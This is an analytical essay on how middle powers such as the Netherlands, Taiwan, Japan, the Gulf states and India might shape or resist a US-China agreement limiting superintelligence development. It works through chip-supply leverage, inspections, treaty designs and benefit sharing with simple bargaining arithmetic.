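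If one of these countries refused to supply the United States, the effect would build up slowly. If American computing power would otherwise double every year, a complete stop in chip deliveries would leave the United States with half of what it expected after one year and a quarter after two, but nearly all of today's computers would still be running. A ban on lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep using the ones it had as long as it could get spare parts. Such a refusal could influence a government making plans for 2030, but would have little influence on one that expected superintelligence within months.

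A supplier that cut off the United States would suffer at once. Customers in North America accounted for about 70 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. ASML's San Diego site builds the light source for its most advanced machines, and American export rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. The US government could therefore stop ASML's sales at least as easily as ASML could stop American chipmaking.

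Suppliers also care which kind of limit the two powers choose. A cap on the number of AI chips would reduce their sales directly. A cap on training would hurt them less, since companies would still buy chips to run existing models for more users. Suppliers could even gain if the United States relaxed its export controls as part of the deal. China bought more than a third of what ASML sold in 2024, even though it could not buy the company's most advanced machines.

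| State | What it could withhold | Likely effect of a US-China limit on it | Could it afford to withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and their servicing | Fewer sales, or more if China could buy freely | For a while, with the rest of the EU behind it |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Much the same, with some relief from the danger of an AI-driven war nearby | Probably not, since it relies on American forces and Nvidia chips |
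| Taiwan | Most AI processors | Lost orders, and perhaps less American interest in defending it | No, because it needs American arms and support against China |
| South Korea | Fast memory | Lost memory orders, or more Chinese ones | Briefly, though Micron could replace some of the supply |
| Gulf states | Sites, electricity and investment | Large data centres might stand partly idle | They could delay projects, but Washington could stop the chips |

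Suppliers would benefit from acting together, because Washington could not punish one and buy the same thing from another. But the United States defends several of them, and China threatens Taiwan, which has the most important factories. The suppliers are more likely to have influence if they offer something that both powers want.

One such offer would be to let inspectors count new chips at the factory. A strict limit on chips would require Taiwan's cooperation, but Beijing, which claims the island, would object if Taiwan signed as a state, and Taiwan would object to Chinese inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency has handled a similar problem since the early 1970s. Taiwan lost its membership when Beijing took over China's seat, but the agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States. An AI inspectorate could count chips at TSMC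 on the same basis.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states don't make advanced chips, but they have money, land and cheap energy. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres led by OpenAI and others. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes this as alignment from a position of strength, because the country used its capital and energy to win access to American models and hardware.

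The computing planned in third countries is too large for a deal to ignore. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days needs 40 megawatts, as calculated earlier, so the campus could do about 125 such runs at once. If a cap covered only computers on American soil, American companies could do the restricted training there, and a Chinese company could do the same in a country friendly to China. MIRI worries that signatories might secretly move research to a country outside the agreement, since even the suspicion of this would weaken trust among the members.

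The cap would therefore have to apply to the computer's owner and user wherever the computer was located, and the host country would have to admit inspectors. The host could ask for something in return, but not much. If it refused to admit inspectors, Washington could withhold the next delivery of chips. If it seized the data centre, it would have hardware it could not easily repair or replace. It could turn to China for new chips, but China does not have many to spare, and the Gulf monarchies also rely on American military protection.

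A moratorium could leave the Gulf states with expensive data centres and too few customers, so their rulers may lobby Washington against it. A deal that allowed some large training runs under inspection might suit them better. They could offer to host a site where the United States and China could monitor each other, although Beijing would need convincing that a host with such close ties to Washington was neutral.

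### A treaty among middle powers

Some campaigners against superintelligence don't want to wait for the two leading countries, so they have designed an agreement for middle powers, states with economic or technical weight but no leading AI programme. They argue that such a state otherwise has to make a "Vassal's Wager" by allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the superpower can control superintelligence and will then still respect its allies' independence.

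The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to impose penalties that would provoke Washington or Beijing. Based on rough figures for 2025, one threshold is harder to meet than the other.

| Possible members | Share of world output | Share of world population |
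|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same, plus India | 34% | 27% |
| The same without India, plus Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh | 34% | 20% |

Rich democracies could easily meet the first condition but would need large developing countries to meet the second. India could bring the agreement into force almost alone, so it could ask for a lot in return. Without India, the rich countries would have to win over several governments that have many concerns more urgent than superintelligence.

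After that, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system, the penalties would grow from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the thresholds in advance, and all members would act at the same time so that the target could not easily single out one of them for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

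The designers hope that each new member will make staying out less attractive, until one superpower joins and leaves the other isolated. In the ten-unit example, the leader expects 4 and the follower 2 without a deal. If trade penalties took 1 from each side while it refused a deal, the surplus from a deal would grow from 4 to 6, but the leader would still get 6 and the follower 4. The coalition would make a deal more attractive without favouring either side.

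In practice the penalties would probably hurt the United States more, because it depends on allied suppliers and customers. If the penalties took 2 from the leader and only 0.5 from the follower, the leader's share would fall to 5.25. Even if Washington was open to a deal with China, it would then have a reason to break up the coalition.

### Can Washington pick the members off?

The plan's designers had assumed that members would share the burden of American retaliation. A critic objected that the United States could instead approach members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. One designer conceded this point, which the first version had not addressed. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, and said the plan ultimately depends on governments truly believing in the danger. He thought leaders would be hard to tempt if they expected that even the best outcome of superintelligence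 would let the United States dismantle their state.

Whether a member should stay would depend heavily on how dangerous it believes superintelligence is. Suppose staying costs a member 1 and Washington offers it 4 to leave, so leaving is worth 5. If the member values a halt to superintelligence at 10, it should stay only if its departure would reduce the chance of a halt by more than 50 percentage points, and few countries have that much influence. If it values a halt at 100 because it thinks its survival is at stake, the threshold falls to 5 points. A penalty of 3 for leaving would lower these thresholds to 20 points and 2 points. But the remaining members would have to impose the penalty, and if several countries leave together, there may be too few left to do it.

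The American government has already shown that it can organise allies and middle powers. Its Pax Silica initiative, which coordinates supply chains for AI, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The EU joined in June 2026, although France had at first opposed it. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell governments that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was apparently a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

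The critic also argued that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The designer replied that an embargo could still slow their programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. That is possible, but an economic plan is much less appealing if it ends in threats of war against nuclear powers. The coalition has its best chance early, while the superpowers still care more about trade than about getting superintelligence first, but few governments are likely to be frightened enough by then to form it.

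### Helping Washington for a price

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggests almost the opposite. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could let the United States dominate the world economy and leave its allies far behind. But China might still win, so the United States needs help. Forethought proposes that Britain, other European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan support it and in return demand guaranteed access to the best models, on the same commercial terms as American firms and with comparable access for their armed forces.

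To make the demand credible, they would have to be willing to sell their chips and equipment to China if the United States refused. They could also build data centres for American companies, buy large stakes in them and, much later, insist on a way to disable data centres in the United States if Washington broke its promise. Forethought's fallback is a superintelligence designed never to help attack or coerce other countries. Forethought admits that to make this truly binding, the United States would have to hand power permanently to a machine that no later president could overrule.

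For most of these countries, the threat to side with China is weak. Taiwan could not make it. Japan and South Korea would risk the alliance that protects them, and China might not give them access to its best models either. The Netherlands is in a better position, but Washington has a strong reply because ASML's machines contain American parts. The threat may still be useful if it is left unstated, because an American government that values allied factories has some reason to avoid angering their owners.

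The plan would also make a US-China limit harder to reach. If allied help raised the leader's no-agreement value from 4 to 6, the surplus from a deal would fall from 4 to 2, and the leader would ask for 7 of the ten units. The allies might get their guarantees, but they would have made an American victory more likely. Forethought thinks they should demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance. By then, however, they would have spent years strengthening the government that has to agree to the pause, and Forethought warns that their leverage shrinks the longer they wait.

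### Preserving a choice

Brookings recommends that middle powers avoid both confrontation and complete dependence. The risk of dependence became concrete in June 2026, when an American export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on them would have lost access because of a decision in Washington.

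Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty" as a remedy. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool large training runs, computing power and data, keep control of how each country uses them, and still buy American products where that makes sense. They would concentrate on AI for power grids, railways, hospitals and other systems where buyers care who controls the software. Brookings advises against using lithography or memory to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation the strategy is meant to avoid. Even without such pressure, Washington could attach new conditions to chip licences or cloud contracts, or use its security ties to discourage countries from taking part.

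Chatham House describes four strategies: specialise in something the world needs, align with one superpower, share resources with similar states, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. It doesn't recommend one strategy for every state. A state that specialises must guess correctly which technology will matter, and a foreign company may then buy its national champion, as Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014. An aligned state relies on its patron remaining willing and able to help. States that share resources need trust and discipline, and a state that hedges needs skilled staff and may make all its suppliers suspicious.

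How much choice middle powers have depends partly on the superpowers. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) predicts that middle powers will have to pick a patron if both superpowers withhold their best models for military reasons. If the two compete to sell AI, any country with a good source of income can buy from either. A limit on further development would probably help the middle powers. Freely available models have trailed the best ones by roughly half a year, so they could mostly catch up if the frontier stood still for a year and the deal let their developers continue up to the same level. A threat to withhold the best models would then be much weaker.

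But a country that follows the advice to build its own capacity could become one of the competitors that a US-China deal has to cover. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips to train models for robots. Rubin chips are considerably faster than H200s, but even with that many H200s, the cluster would need only about a day to perform the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a single run. Japan has no plan to race for superintelligence, but Chinese negotiators would still ask who inspects the cluster, much as the Soviets asked about French missiles.

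Middle powers could also serve as neutral experts. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) calls on them to build well-funded AI safety institutions modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to keep trying to involve both superpowers. Such an institution might help Washington and Beijing agree on how to test a model without either having to adopt the other's methods. The institution would need access to the models, and Capri accepts that middle powers depend on the American companies that own them.

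### Would a two-power deal be a cartel?

If the United States and China capped their own models and denied chips to everyone else, the deal could look to Brazil or India like a cartel, in which a few sellers agree to limit what they produce and keep newcomers out of the market. India made a similar objection to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" because five countries kept weapons that the rest had to renounce.

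Whether the charge is fair depends on the terms. Suppose the two leaders stop at a capability of 100 while a third country is at 30. If that country may build up to 100 under the same inspections, the deal gives it a chance to catch up that it would never have had in a race. If an embargo on chips keeps it at 30, the deal preserves the leaders' advantage. There may be a safety reason for the embargo, since each additional programme near the cap must be inspected and could exceed it, but the country at 30 would have good reason to ask why it should bear the burden of reducing that risk.

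The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would also bind its two founders, the United States and China. But it would keep current AI applications available while setting a training limit below what some existing models needed. Even if nobody intended it, American and Chinese companies could therefore profit from selling models that newcomers were not allowed to match, at least until training methods improved.

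Outsiders would also want to know when the restrictions end. Scher and colleagues suggest they might be lifted once safety researchers have a record of success over several years, misuse is strongly controlled, and a globally monitored project is in place to continue development. These conditions are sensible, but someone has to judge whether the world has met them. If only Washington and Beijing can decide, other countries may suspect that commercial interests will influence the decision.

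States that feel excluded can cause problems for a treaty even if they'll never train a leading model. MIRI points out that a few expert researchers who moved abroad could greatly strengthen a programme there, and that companies free of the treaty's rules could undercut those that had to follow them. Monitoring outsiders takes money and intelligence officers, which small members are least able to spare. Excluded states can also join other groups. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan joined both it and Pax Silica. But the poorest countries have little to bargain with, and AI Frontiers expects AI to disrupt the digital jobs that some of them hoped would make them richer.

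### What sharing the benefits could buy

MIRI proposes that the coalition give member countries access to its computers for useful purposes, and give poorer members technical help and a discount on monitoring costs. This would be fairer, and it would also give members a reason to keep to the deal, because they could lose these benefits by breaking it.

A small state could, for example, earn 2 units by secretly hosting a forbidden data centre. If inspectors find it, the state loses this income and its share of the deal's benefits, B. With a 25 percent chance of discovery, hosting is worth 0.75 × (2 + B) on average, so the state does better by refusing only if B is above 6. With a 50 percent chance, B only has to exceed 2. Sharing and inspection can therefore partly replace each other, and better inspection reduces the share needed to keep small states in the deal.

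Civilian technology that coalition members share can be diverted to other uses. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A coalition that handed out AI chips would have more places to inspect. If it instead offered supervised use of its own computers, it could see what people did with them and cut off anyone who misused them.

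For the recipient, that power to cut off access is the main weakness of the offer. The American order of June 2026 showed how suddenly access can end. Governments also remember the COVID-19 pandemic. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half, and rich countries had bought most of the early supply. If AI became as valuable as its developers expect, the countries that had it would be at least as tempted to keep it for themselves.

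The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a possible model for giving poorer countries access to computing power. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept 90 tonnes of reactor fuel material there, which a country can buy if its normal supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The members of an AI deal could similarly put computers in a neutral country under the control of an international body. At the price of about $31,000 a chip implied by MIRI's figures, a centre with 29,000 chips would cost around $900 million, excluding the building and electricity. That is about 0.13 percent of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. The chips for twenty such centres would cost less than 3 percent of that investment, and the centres would give poorer countries computing power that neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off alone.
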